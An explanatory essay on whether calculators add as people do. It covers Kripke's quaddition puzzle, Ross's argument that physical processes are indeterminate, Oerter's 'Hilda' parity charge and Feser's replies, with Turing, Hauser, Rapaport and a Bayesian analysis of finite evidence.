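# Do machines add if other people do? The charge of a double standard about finite evidence

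## What it means to add, and why finite evidence leaves doubt

Philosophers of mind agree that a calculator displays the right answers, but disagree about whether producing them amounts to adding or only to a good imitation of it. Suppose a woman called Hilda and a pocket calculator both answer every sum on the same list correctly. Some philosophers hold that Hilda has added and the calculator has not, partly because no finite list of correct answers proves that whatever produced it was adding. The double-standard charge is that Hilda's list is just as finite, so if finite evidence counts against the calculator, it must count against her as well.

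The physicist Robert Oerter (2013) introduced Hilda in a blog post called *Feser and Ross and me*. She stands for any other person whose adding we can judge only by what they say and do. It is not obvious why her correct answers should leave any doubt about whether she is adding. The reason depends on what sort of thing addition is.

### Functions and lists

Addition is a function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers and the output is their sum. *Kripkenstein* (2009), a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, compares a function to a machine with a slot for inputs and a slot for outputs. The comparison is useful but risky here, because the dispute is about how real machines relate to functions.

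A function is also different from the symbol for it. "23", "XXIII" and the binary numeral "10111" are three names for one number, and "+" and "plus" are two names for one function. Marks on paper make a true or false claim only once it is clear what they stand for. "10111 + 1 = 11000" is true if the writer is using base two and false if the writer is using base ten, though arithmetic is the same in both cases.

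Addition gives the sum of any two numbers, however large, including pairs that nobody will ever write down. A record of someone's sums contains only finitely many of these. When a child learns to add, we take her to have learned something that goes beyond the examples she was shown. Saul Kripke, the American philosopher whose work set off the modern debate, described this ordinary view in a passage that *Meaning and Rule-Following* (Sanson, 2014) reproduces. Although he has computed only finitely many sums, he wrote, "the rule determines my answer for indefinitely many new sums".

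A finite list does not, by itself, determine a single rule. A list with a thousand entries is logically compatible with any answer to question 1,001. Oerter explains this with the example of fitting a curve to data, where scientists face the same difficulty. Exactly one quadratic curve passes through three data points that do not lie on a straight line, but infinitely many other curves pass through them too. If the points are at positions a, b and c, adding any nonzero multiple of (x − a)(x − b)(x − c) to the quadratic gives another such curve. The added term is zero only at those three positions, so the new curve passes through the same points but differs from the quadratic everywhere else.

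### Quaddition

Kripke built a rival of this kind for addition. He called it "quus", or quaddition, and defined it as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

This function is as well defined as addition, even though it looks like a joke. For any two numbers there is exactly one right answer, and anyone who can add and can recognise a number below 57 could work it out.

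| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |
| 68 and 100 | 168 | 5 |

The two functions agree on all 56 × 56 = 3,136 pairs of positive whole numbers below 57. They disagree on every other pair, because a sum that includes a number of 57 or more is never 5.

Kripke supposes that he has never used a number of 57 or more and is now asked for 68 + 57. He answers 125. A sceptic replies that, to keep using "plus" as he always has, he should have answered 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" might be correct: it might be the sum of the two numbers, and it might be the answer that fits what the speaker has meant by "plus". The sceptic disputes only the second. He suggests that Kripke's earlier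 answers may all have been quaddition, which would make 125 the mistake.

Checking the earlier answers does not help, because addition and quaddition both give every one of them. Even if Kripke had worked through all 3,136 of the smaller problems, his answers would still fit both. He also cannot reply that he has always said "plus" and never "quus". Feser (2013) points out in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that the dispute is about what Kripke meant by "plus".

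Almost everyone will find the suggestion absurd, and Kripke agrees that it is wild. *Kripkenstein* uses an example to show how firmly we reject it. You buy two textbooks, one for $68 and one for $57, and tell yourself that 57 + 68 = 5, so you owe five dollars. We are sure that what you said is false, but it would be true if you had meant quaddition by "+". So we are all confident that we meant addition. The sceptic challenges us to find what, in the record or anywhere else, makes that confidence right.

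Most people have used numbers far above 57, and their answers rule out quaddition with a threshold of 57 unless the sceptic dismisses those answers as mistakes. But he can simply raise the threshold. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, moves it to 3,998,702 and notes that a higher number is always available. For any finite record, we can define a variant of quaddition that agrees with addition for numbers up to the largest in the record and gives 5 beyond it. This variant fits every entry. A further test with larger numbers may refute it, but the same method then yields a new variant that fits the longer record. Testing can rule out any particular rival to addition but not all of them, because there are infinitely many and each test rules out only some.

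The number 5 isn't essential either. In a passage that Oerter quotes, the philosopher James Ross makes the output one more than the true sum, and he puts the threshold at 10^40 years so that the divergence comes after the likely end of the universe. Richard Wein, in a guest post on Oerter's blog, found this choice strange, because a system can already calculate with a larger number of years than that. His own version sets the threshold above the largest number the calculator can represent, so on a machine with room for eight digits the threshold is 100 million. Someone could then enter every sum the machine accepts without finding one where addition and the variant give different answers. Kripke makes much the same argument about people, with a threshold above any number a person could handle.

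### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Two quite different conclusions might follow from the fact that a record fits both addition and quaddition, and much of the argument about Hilda depends on distinguishing them.

Evidence underdetermines the choice between hypotheses when it fits several incompatible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. Suppose I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. I can work out that you did not buy six oranges, which would have cost $12, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other mixture that comes to $10. Only one of these is what you bought, and I could find out which by looking in your bag.

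In a variation of the story, you have telephoned the shop and asked for ten dollars' worth of apples and oranges, and nobody has filled the order yet. There is no correct answer to how many oranges you ordered, because you left the number open. Neither a recording of the call nor a perfect memory of it would supply one. This is an example of indeterminacy, in which the facts themselves, not just someone's evidence, fail to settle which possibility holds.

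If Hilda's case is one of underdetermination, she may be adding in the fullest sense, although her answers do not prove it. If it is one of indeterminacy, nothing about her makes what she does addition rather than quaddition, so even knowing everything about her would not settle the question. The same goes for the calculator. The debate is about whether there is a fact about which function a person or a machine is carrying out. Feser warns that "indeterminate" here has nothing to do with quantum mechanics, free will or whether causes fix their effects.

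A finite record by itself shows only underdetermination, meaning that it fits more than one rule. There can still be a fact about which rule is being followed, just as there is a fact about which fruit is in the bag even though I haven't seen it. The conclusion that there is no fact about what Hilda or the calculator is doing needs a premise beyond the fact that the record is finite.

### Where the puzzle comes from

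Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, published the best-known forerunner of quaddition in 1955. He invented a colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone first observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. Suppose the date is tomorrow. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that the first emerald dug up next week will be blue. Yet everybody expects it to be green. Goodman's puzzle was about prediction, because he wanted to know what makes it reasonable to expect green and not blue.

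Kripke's puzzle is about meaning. He set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had written that "no course of action could be determined by a rule" because any course of action can be made out to accord with it. Kripke did not claim that his reading of Wittgenstein was correct, and he did not endorse the views he set out, as Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Arithmetic is his clearest case, but he also asks how someone who sees a table at the foot of the Eiffel Tower for the first time knows that "table" applies to it. Perhaps by "table" she has always meant "tabair", which covers tables everywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, and chairs there. "Grue" can also be used to raise doubts about meaning, since a sceptic can ask whether someone who says "green"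 has meant grue all along.

The sceptic in Kripke's book first questions whether Kripke himself meant addition by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses how much the sceptic concedes: a perfect memory of past use, faultless reasoning and access to every relevant fact about one's own mind and behaviour. If a speaker with all those advantages still cannot find a fact that makes addition what they meant, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. And if there was none in the past, there is none now. On the usual reading, then, the sceptic is arguing that what "plus" means is indeterminate for everyone who has ever used the word.

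Kripke's book first introduces machines as a possible answer to the doubt. Perhaps a person means addition because she is, in effect, a machine whose workings embody that function. Kripke rejects this suggestion. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) draws out the consequence for computers, which is that however many outputs a computer produces, its physical features do not settle whether it is carrying out addition or quaddition. Kripke directed this point against the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

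Kripke's sceptic treats people and machines alike, so nobody could accuse him of a double standard. The accusation becomes possible only when someone exempts people, as Ross (1992) did in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. He kept Kripke's doubt for calculators and every other purely physical process, but held that human thought escapes it. Others still argue this way. Hackett's *Kripke and the tortoise* responds to a short argument by the philosopher Philip Goff, who holds that the behaviour of a calculator or a brain always allows several interpretations, while what goes on in a mind is definite.

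### Four verdicts

Given their matching columns, one might say that Hilda and the calculator both add. Philosophers who take this view may disagree about why. They may appeal to how each works inside, how reliably each gets the right answers, or the role that sums play in the life around them.

Or one might agree with Ross that only Hilda adds. Feser defends a milder view, in which the calculator also adds, but only in a sense that derives from the people who designed it and use it.

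It may also be that neither Hilda nor the calculator adds, if adding is as demanding as Ross makes it. He thinks of it as a "pure function", a form of thought that is wholly present in a single case and settles every possible case. Wein sees no reason to believe that anyone's thinking has this form. Hilda and the calculator would still get their sums right, and we could still call that "adding" in the everyday sense.

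The remaining verdict is that we cannot tell whether Hilda or the calculator is adding. There may be a definite fact about what each is doing, but we cannot learn it from a list of answers. Oerter took this position when he introduced Hilda. He wrote that if Ross's reasoning is sound, he can never know whether another person can add, and for the same reason he cannot say for sure that a machine is not adding.

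## The case for one standard for people and machines

Oerter introduced Hilda in reply to Ross, who had concluded that a calculating machine "never adds". Ross allows that it does something very like adding. It gets the results we get, perhaps more reliably, so we use the same word for it. But he calls this simulation and compares it to a flight simulator, which really trains a pilot although nobody in it is flying. One of his reasons is that whatever a machine has displayed so far always also fits some function other than addition.

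In his post of 15 October 2013, Oerter applied that reason to Hilda. However many questions I ask her, I end up with a finite amount of data, just as I do from pressing the calculator's keys. Those data cannot tell me whether she is adding or only simulating addition, but Oerter did not conclude that Hilda can't add. She may be doing something perfectly definite that I am in no position to confirm. But then the calculator may be too, and the argument can be set out in steps:

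1. My evidence about whether Hilda adds is a finite record of what she says and does.
2. Any such record fits both the hypothesis that she is adding and the hypothesis that she is only simulating addition.
3. Evidence that fits two incompatible hypotheses equally well cannot, by itself, establish either of them.
4. So the record cannot establish that Hilda adds, and it cannot establish that she does not.
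5. If evidence of a given kind cannot establish that a person adds, it cannot establish that a machine adds, and the same holds for showing that either does not. (This is the parity principle.)
6. So a record of the same kind cannot establish that a calculator adds, and it cannot establish that it does not.

Ross holds that the calculator does not add, so he needs more than a lack of proof that it does. No list of correct sums could establish that it does not.

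Most of us would say we know Hilda can add, and these steps don't rule that out. They imply only that if we know it, we know it from something besides the record.

An example supports the parity principle. Suppose Hilda and the calculator print their answers to the same thousand sums on identical sheets of paper, and somebody shuffles the sheets. I can't tell which is which, so whatever I conclude from one I must also conclude from the other. If I then learn which sheet is Hilda's and become more confident that she was adding, the extra confidence must come from something I already believed about her, since the sheet has not changed.

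The parity principle allows us to treat identical work differently when we have other evidence to distinguish the cases. Suppose two students hand in identical, perfect chemistry papers, and the teacher discovers that one of them bought the answers the night before. She is right to doubt that this student knows any chemistry, because the purchase is further evidence. She would be making a mistake only if she gave the answers on the page as her reason for failing one student and passing the other.

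We may also have a kind of evidence about machines that we lack about people. Oerter points out in a footnote that we can open up a machine, trace its circuits and work out what it will do with a given input. Nobody can do this with Hilda's brain, or "not yet, at any rate". Philosophers disagree about whether a circuit diagram settles which function a machine is carrying out, but it still gives us more evidence about a calculator's workings than we have about Hilda's.

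### Two identical sets of data

Oerter gave up the Hilda example on 5 November, after Feser objected that it didn't account for the role of the "purely physical" in Ross's argument. Ten days later, he made a related argument without Hilda in *A Pointless Point about Data Points* (2013). It deals with one part of Ross's case, the comparison between a machine's outputs and a finite set of points that many curves can pass through. Oerter calls this the problem of limited data.

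He asks us to collect N input-output pairs from a process that Ross considers determinate, such as a person adding, and N pairs for the same inputs from a process that Ross considers indeterminate, such as a computer simulating addition. Ross allows that the simulation can be very close. So unless the person makes a mistake, the two sets of data will be identical, and we won't be able to tell from them which process produced which.

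The same infinitely many functions fit the computer's pairs and the person's. If this is a reason to think that the computer's process is indeterminate, it is an equally good reason to think that the person's is too. Ross can't accept that the person's process is indeterminate, because his argument requires human adding to be determinate. Oerter writes that the problem of limited data strengthens Ross's case about machines "to the exact extent that it weakens his case" about people.

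Oerter argues that running into the problem of limited data is no evidence of whether the process behind the data was determinate, because we would run into it either way.

Ross himself agrees that correct outputs do not reveal the process behind them. He describes a device that goes to an address, picks up an envelope containing the answer and hands it over unopened. Its outputs could match those of addition, yet it would not be adding. Ross uses this example against machines, but a person could do much the same. Hilda might be reading her answers from a hidden table or reciting a memorized list. We don't suspect her of this, but her answers alone don't rule it out.

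One reader, commenting under Oerter's post, objected that this reply doesn't address Ross's argument, which the reader thought had nothing to do with the limits of evidence, and that Ross's appeals to underdetermination are misleading. Ross's paper gives this reading some support. When he imagines functions that diverge only after a machine has worn out, he says that this illustrates the indeterminacy but is not its basis. But a page later he lists the points on a curve among the examples that "show" why machines cannot add, and Oerter's argument does block that use of them. If Ross has another basis for his conclusion, it must be a fact about physical processes that would hold however much data we had.

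### Turing and the polite convention

People demanded consistency about minds and machines long before the debate over quaddition. In a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of its own thoughts and feelings, not by putting symbols together by chance, and know what it had written. The British mathematician Alan Turing answered him in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

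Turing took Jefferson's standard to its extreme. If thinking can be confirmed only from the inside, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind except one's own. Turing conceded that it might be the most logical view, but said it makes conversation difficult, because A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the opposite. Instead of arguing about this for ever, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

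Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist. Jefferson must therefore be willing to judge other people's minds by what they say and do, and Turing thought he would probably accept the same sort of test for a machine. Teachers already use such a test in the viva voce, or oral examination, where they question a student to discover whether he understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

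In Turing's example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. If a machine could keep answering like this, Turing did not think Jefferson would still call its performance "an easy contrivance", a description that would suit a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

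We could give Hilda an oral exam in arithmetic and ask why she carries a one, whether 68 + 57 must equal 57 + 68, or whether sums ever stop growing as the numbers being added grow. Good answers would make it very unlikely that she was reciting a list. They would not rule out every variant of quaddition, because an oral exam is also finite, and the sceptic can ask what she means by "bigger" and "sum" just as he asked what she means by "plus".

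Turing asks for more than Oerter does. Oerter claims that evidence too weak to prove the point about a person is also too weak to prove it about a machine. Turing suggests that if a performance satisfies us in a person, it should satisfy us in a machine. This is harder to defend, because when Hilda passes a viva I have more to go on than her answers. For one thing, I know she is human, and the polite convention that everyone thinks may rest partly on that. Turing did not try to prove the convention true. He said he did not mean to deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he thought we need not solve it before deciding how to test a machine.

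The same paper describes a machine whose past answers don't reveal what it will do next. Turing had set up a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to use these replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

An observer with a long list of the replies would have been in a worse position than someone with a list of Hilda's sums, because the observer would not have seen even a possible pattern. But there was a program, and Turing knew what it was, so the observer's failure to work it out did not show that the machine was doing nothing in particular. Ross could still deny that the physical computer really carried out the function that Turing's program described, but he would need a reason other than the observer's ignorance.

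### Is a pocket calculator a thinking thing?

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, Larry Hauser (1993) used a calculator he named Cal to make the demand for consistency. He argued that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people would accept each premise on its own, but most would reject the conclusion.

Hauser accepts it. He takes each feature that a critic might say Cal lacks and asks whether we could show that other people have it. He finds that the standards that would disqualify Cal tend either to disqualify us too or to be ones that people can check only in themselves. Hauser says that a critic who applies such a standard only to machines has assumed the point in dispute.

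Consciousness is his first example. If real calculating requires an inner experience, I cannot confirm that anybody else has ever calculated. Free will raises a similar problem. If my evidence for it is that I feel free, I can't detect it in others, and if that feeling is not good evidence, I may not be able to detect it in myself.

Hauser answers at greater length the objection that Cal's symbols mean nothing to Cal. The philosopher John Searle had argued that the symbols in a computer are about something only for us. Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, argued that the word "dog" means dogs to me partly because seeing and hearing real dogs can prompt me to use it, and that nothing similar links a computer's symbols to the world. Hauser replies that the words of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, surely meant something to her. He adds that numbers are an awkward example for Dretske,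 because nobody has seen or heard one. Perhaps a numeral means a number only to someone who can use it to count things. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her own breaths, and Hauser thinks it is enough if Cal can count key presses.

The remaining objection is that a single ability isn't enough to make something a thinker or even a calculator. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do sums by exactly the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't merely because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser could also follow the procedure himself with pencil and paper, and he would certainly be calculating. He concludes that if all three follow the same addition procedure, Cal adds if Hauser does, and in exactly the same sense.

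A sceptic about quaddition will ask what makes "the same addition procedure" a procedure for addition and not for quaddition, and Hauser doesn't say. Ross would object for a different reason. He thinks that adding is a form of understanding, so he doesn't count "following a routine or algorithm" as adding, any more than guessing or estimating. On that view Hauser with his pencil might not be adding either, nor might a child who carries the one because her teacher told her to. Ross can hold this view without a double standard if he applies it to the child as well as to Cal. But it makes his claim that people add harder to support from their performance, because a person who understands and a person who follows the routine can write down the same figures.

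The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replied to Hauser in *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993). He accepted that Cal calculates, and could not see on what basis anyone would deny it, but he objected to the word "thinking". In a minimal sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Rapaport agreed that Cal thinks in this sense, though he found the conclusion unexciting. In a maximal sense, something thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass Turing's test. Cal falls far short of this, since it cannot set itself a problem or interpret its own display, and does not know what the number 1 is.

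The full exchange appears in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, with Hauser's answer. Hauser doubts that "thinking" has two senses here. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but it contains water in the same sense. He also points out that the modest claim is less safe than Rapaport supposes, since Searle and Dretske both deny that calculators really add. Ross would deny it too.

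Rapaport supports equal treatment when he answers the common criticism that a computer can do only what we tell it to do. If this means that its physical makeup or its program limits what it can do, he replies, then the same is true of us, so "either we both can think, or neither of us can".

Rapaport also asks how simple a calculator could become before it stopped calculating. He first considers one that can add only 2 and 3. He then considers a "calculator" he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back. His next examples are a slip of paper with the whole sum written on it and a book of mathematical tables. He suspects that we cross a boundary somewhere in this series, perhaps between devices that run a program and things that merely have text on them, but he is not certain.

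The cardboard is a good test of how much a record of correct answers can show, because its answer to the one question it can take has always been correct. A printed table of the thousand sums on Hilda's list would match her answers and the calculator's perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that the table adds. So when we credit Hilda with adding, we must already be relying on more than her correct answers. Defenders of the calculator also rely on more than correct answers. Hauser talks about Cal's procedure, and Rapaport about the running of a program.

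### What a thousand correct sums can change

It is possible to put numbers on how little the record does to separate Hilda from the calculator. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, tells us how to revise our odds between two hypotheses when we get new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

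Suppose one hypothesis is that the agent adds, and the other is that it quadds with a threshold higher than any number in the test. The evidence is a thousand correct sums. An agent that either adds or quadds without slips is certain to produce this record, because the two functions agree on every sum in the test. The evidence therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

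Suppose I start with odds of 99 to 1 that Hilda is adding and 1 to 1 that the calculator is. I made up these figures, but any others would work the same way.

| | Odds before the test | Multiply by | Odds after the test | Probability of adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilda | 99 to 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| Calculator | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

I end where I began. A million correct sums would not help, provided the threshold was higher still.

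Hilda is human and might slip, so perhaps she has only a one in five chance of getting through a thousand sums without an error. That makes no difference as long as she would be just as likely to slip if she were quadding, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1.

The test still has some value. Suppose there is a third possibility, that the calculator is faulty and has only a 99% chance of getting each sum right. Such a calculator would get a thousand sums right in a row about once in 23,000 attempts. If I start by thinking the three possibilities equally likely, a perfect record nearly rules out the fault. The probability that the calculator adds then rises from a third to almost exactly a half, and so does the probability that it quadds. I have learned that the calculator is reliable, but I am no closer to knowing which of the two functions it computes.

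A test can also detect some kinds of quaddition. Suppose that, for both Hilda and the calculator, half of the probability I gave to quadding belonged to versions with a threshold low enough for the test to detect. A perfect record then doubles the odds in favour of adding, from 99 to 1 to 198 to 1 for Hilda, and from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 for the calculator. I am now more confident that both add, but Hilda's odds are still 99 times the calculator's, as they were before the test.

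These calculations assume there is a fact about which function the agent is carrying out. Ross would want to add the hypothesis that the calculator is carrying out no function at all. But he accepts that such a machine could reliably give the answers we give, so a perfect record is no less likely on his hypothesis than on the others, and it can't raise the odds of adding against his hypothesis. This restates the problem of limited data in terms of probability.

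So it can be reasonable to feel sure about Hilda and unsure about the calculator after seeing identical lists of answers. The whole difference came from the starting odds. Anyone who holds those odds has to defend them with background evidence, such as what we know about human beings and how they learn arithmetic, because the thousand sums can't justify them. A person applies a double standard when they doubt the calculator because its record is finite but ignore that Hilda's record is finite too.

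The parity principle does not imply that the calculator adds. Someone can respect the principle and deny that either the calculator or Hilda adds in Ross's demanding sense, as Wein does. Someone can also respect it and hold that only Hilda adds, if the two differ in some relevant way that does not depend on the list of answers. Ross believes they do, because he thinks that a calculator is wholly physical and that a person who adds is not.

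## The case that machines cannot add because they are wholly physical

Ross's main argument does not depend on counting a calculator's answers. It depends on what kind of thing a calculator is. In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking is thinking that has a definite mathematical or logical form, such as adding. It is determinate if there is a fact about which form it has, so that someone who is adding is not equally quadding. Ross concludes only that such thinking cannot be *wholly* physical. He is arguing against physicalism about thought, the view that thinking is nothing more than a physical process. Formal thinking may still have a physical medium, such as speech, and human beings may be unable to think without feeling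 or sensation.

He has no doubt that everything going on inside an adding machine or a personal computer is physical. So if adding is determinate and nothing physical is determinate, these machines do not add. This conclusion would follow even if a machine had never displayed an answer.

### Adding two elevens

Someone who adds 11 and 11 gets 22. According to Ross, what she does in that one sum would have given 44 if she had been adding 22 and 22, and the right answer for any other pair of numbers, as long as she made no mistake. He calls addition a pure function, meaning that the whole of it is present each time she adds, whatever the numbers are.

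Producing the right output is not enough to count as performing a function. Doubling 2 and squaring 2 both give 4, so a person adding 2 and 2 may write down the square of 2 without having squared anything. The two functions differ in what she would have written for 3, which is 6 if she was doubling and 9 if she was squaring. Ross therefore denies that a function is its list of inputs and outputs. He calls the list "the logical tail of the comet" and says the function is the form by which inputs yield outputs.

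Wein complains that mathematicians use the word "function" for an abstraction, while the activity we call "squaring" is a messy and fallible process in the world. He says he has no idea what it would mean for the process to take the form of the abstraction.

Ross doesn't expect anyone to finish every sum, because some numbers are too long to remember or would take more than a lifetime to say. He thinks these limits restrict which sums a person can do but don't change what she is doing when she adds. Similarly, he says, if he joined all the sentences in yesterday's *Times* into one statement with "and", he would be performing the same operation that would join a string of sentences too long for anybody to think of.

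Ross excuses people's limits, so he cannot fairly object that a calculator has room for only eight digits. He has to argue that nothing in the calculator determines what the answers to longer sums should be, whether or not it could display them.

Ross argues from logic that people's thoughts have such definite forms. Modus ponens is the pattern of reasoning that goes from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The pattern is valid, which means that no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Validity therefore concerns every possible argument of the form, but it is also a feature of a single piece of reasoning that someone carries out. Ross argues that if this person's reasoning were no more modus ponens than some other pattern that leads from true premises to a false conclusion in other cases, there would be no real difference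 between reasoning validly and reasoning invalidly.

He admits in a footnote that any valid argument also fits some invalid patterns, such as "P, therefore C", which covers every step from one statement to another. So fitting more than one pattern is not a problem by itself. He insists only that there must be a valid pattern that the reasoning definitely has. He also argues that nobody can coherently deny having determinate thoughts, because the denial would itself have to be a determinate thought.

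### From "no fact of the matter" to "never adds"

To argue that physical processes are never determinate, Ross adapts quaddition. His variant is:

x (\*) y = x + y, if y is less than 10^40 years

x (\*) y = x + y + 1, otherwise

For small numbers, (\*) is ordinary addition, so 2 (\*) 3 = 5. Ross chose the threshold to outlast the universe, and it is roughly 7 × 10^29 times the universe's current age of about 14 billion years. Ross adds that the difference might lie in what a machine would have done in circumstances that never arise. If so, even an infinite record would not contain it.

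Ross concludes that nothing physical about a machine rules out its carrying out the rival function. Critics reply that he has shown only that we can't find out which function it carries out. If Ross is right, then on Kripke's view there is no fact about which function the machine carries out. Ross says Kripke ought to have concluded that the machine is not adding, because whatever adds must be carrying out addition and not some function incompatible with it. If what the machine does is no more addition than it is the rival function, then it is neither. This is true of each sum the machine does, so the machine never adds.

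The telephone order for ten dollars' worth of apples and oranges makes this step easier to accept. There is no answer to how many oranges you ordered, but it is definitely false that you ordered exactly two, because you would have had to settle on two. For the same reason, it is false that you ordered exactly one or exactly three. Kripke's verdict is like saying that there is no answer to how many oranges you ordered, and Ross's is like saying that you did not order exactly two.

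Antonio Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, defends the same step with a simpler device. A wire receives pulses of electricity at one end and passes the same number out at the other, but it can carry at most ten. We might say that it computes the identity function, which returns its input, and that it fails beyond ten. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, people prefer a function that returns its input up to ten and 0 after that, and they say the wire computes this function flawlessly. People on both planets agree on every physical fact about the wire.

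Ramos-Díaz holds that the wire in itself computes neither function ("If it realizes all, it realizes none"), because nothing physical favours either and it can't be computing both. If it computed both, he argues, the correct output for eleven pulses would be both eleven and zero.

Wein finds nothing remarkable in saying that a calculator realizes both addition and his own variant of quaddition. The calculator cannot display the variant's threshold, so it gives the answers for both functions equally well. Realizing both is contradictory only if carrying out a function also settles what the right answers would be to questions the device can never take, as Ross and Ramos-Díaz think it does. But a critic who uses "add" in Wein's looser sense can accept everything they say about physical processes and still say that calculators add.

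### Why thought is supposed to escape

Kripke asked how we could tell whether a human organism, taken as a concrete object, computes plus or quus. Ross answers that if a person were only a concrete physical object, she would compute neither. Since people do add, he concludes that they are "not just concrete physical objects". He applies the same standard to people and machines, because he thinks Hilda's body, considered alone, is in the same position as the calculator.

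Ross's argument still faces a problem, because the doubts of Kripke's sceptic cover minds as well as bodies. The sceptic asked what a sentence means when it runs silently through someone's mind, and he argued that mental images could be interpreted in more than one way. If his doubt applies to everything in the mind, being immaterial does not make thoughts determinate, and Ross has no reason to exempt people from it.

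Feser acknowledges that Ross could have been clearer about this and tries to fill the gap. He distinguishes concepts from images and sensations, which are bodily according to the Aristotelian tradition he and Ross share. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides so that it looks different from one with 1,002, but we can think about the first and not the second. So, he argues, the sceptic may be right that images are indeterminate but wrong that thoughts are.

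Kripke called the suggestion that meaning addition is a basic state of its own kind desperate. He could not see how a finite state in a finite mind could be such that it could not be interpreted as meaning quaddition. Feser replies that this treats a thought like a mark on paper, which exists first and acquires a meaning later. Following the logicians Francis Parker and Henry Veatch, he contrasts a barber's pole with a concept. We can describe the pole's shape and colours without mentioning barbers, so it might have stood for something else. A concept, he says, has no nature apart from what it is about, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret.

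If thoughts of the kind Feser describes exist, the sceptic's doubt does not apply to them. But he describes what a thought must be like to escape the doubt without explaining how anything could be like that. Feser accepts that this may leave meaning mysterious, but he says mystery is better than the incoherence of denying that we mean anything.

### The exchange over Hilda

On 18 October 2013, three days after Oerter introduced Hilda, Feser (2013) replied in a blog post that Oerter had confused two claims: that there is no fact about which function a system computes, and that the system's physical properties alone do not settle it. Feser took Ross to be making only the second claim, about both Hilda and the calculator. He held that the intentions of the people who design and use the calculator settle which function it computes, and that an immaterial aspect of human nature settles this for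 Hilda. He therefore saw "no double standard here at all". He said that how an observer can know that Hilda is adding was a separate problem about other minds.

Oerter answered on 19 October that Ross had gone further than this and said that the calculator does not add, not merely that the physical facts leave its function open. *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), a post by another blogger following the exchange, agreed with Oerter's reading of Ross.

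Feser replied the same day that Ross also says the machine adds "by simulation", much as a puppet walks. More importantly, Feser argued that even if Ross had been inconsistent about Hilda, it would not follow that any physical process is determinate. Ross would only need to say more about her, and Feser listed three ways of doing so:

- Hilda and the machine both add, in related but different senses, and neither does so because of its physical properties alone.
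- Hilda's body does not add at all, any more than the machine does, but she has a separate immaterial mind that does. This is the view of the mind associated with René Descartes.
- Neither of them adds. Feser attributes this view to eliminative materialists, who keep physicalism and give up formal thinking.

Ross would accept only the option on which both add. But all three options treat Hilda's body and the machine in the same way, as consistency requires.

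On 21 October Oerter restated the charge in stricter terms. By "adding" he had meant carrying out the pure function of addition, not simulating it. Ross says that people can do this but computers cannot, for reasons that Oerter labelled A, B and C without spelling them out. Oerter claimed that these reasons apply equally to Hilda, which would commit Ross to saying both that she can add and that she cannot. He concluded that with this contradiction "the whole argument falls to pieces."

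Feser's answer of 29 October took A, B and C to be the two premises and the conclusion of Ross's basic argument. Feser then added the steps needed to reach a verdict on machines and on people:

A. Formal thinking is always determinate.

B. Physical processes are never determinate.

C. So formal thinking is never a physical process. (This follows from A and B)

D. Every machine is purely physical.

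E. So machines do not think formally. (From C and D)

F. We think formally.

G. So we are not purely physical. (From C and F)

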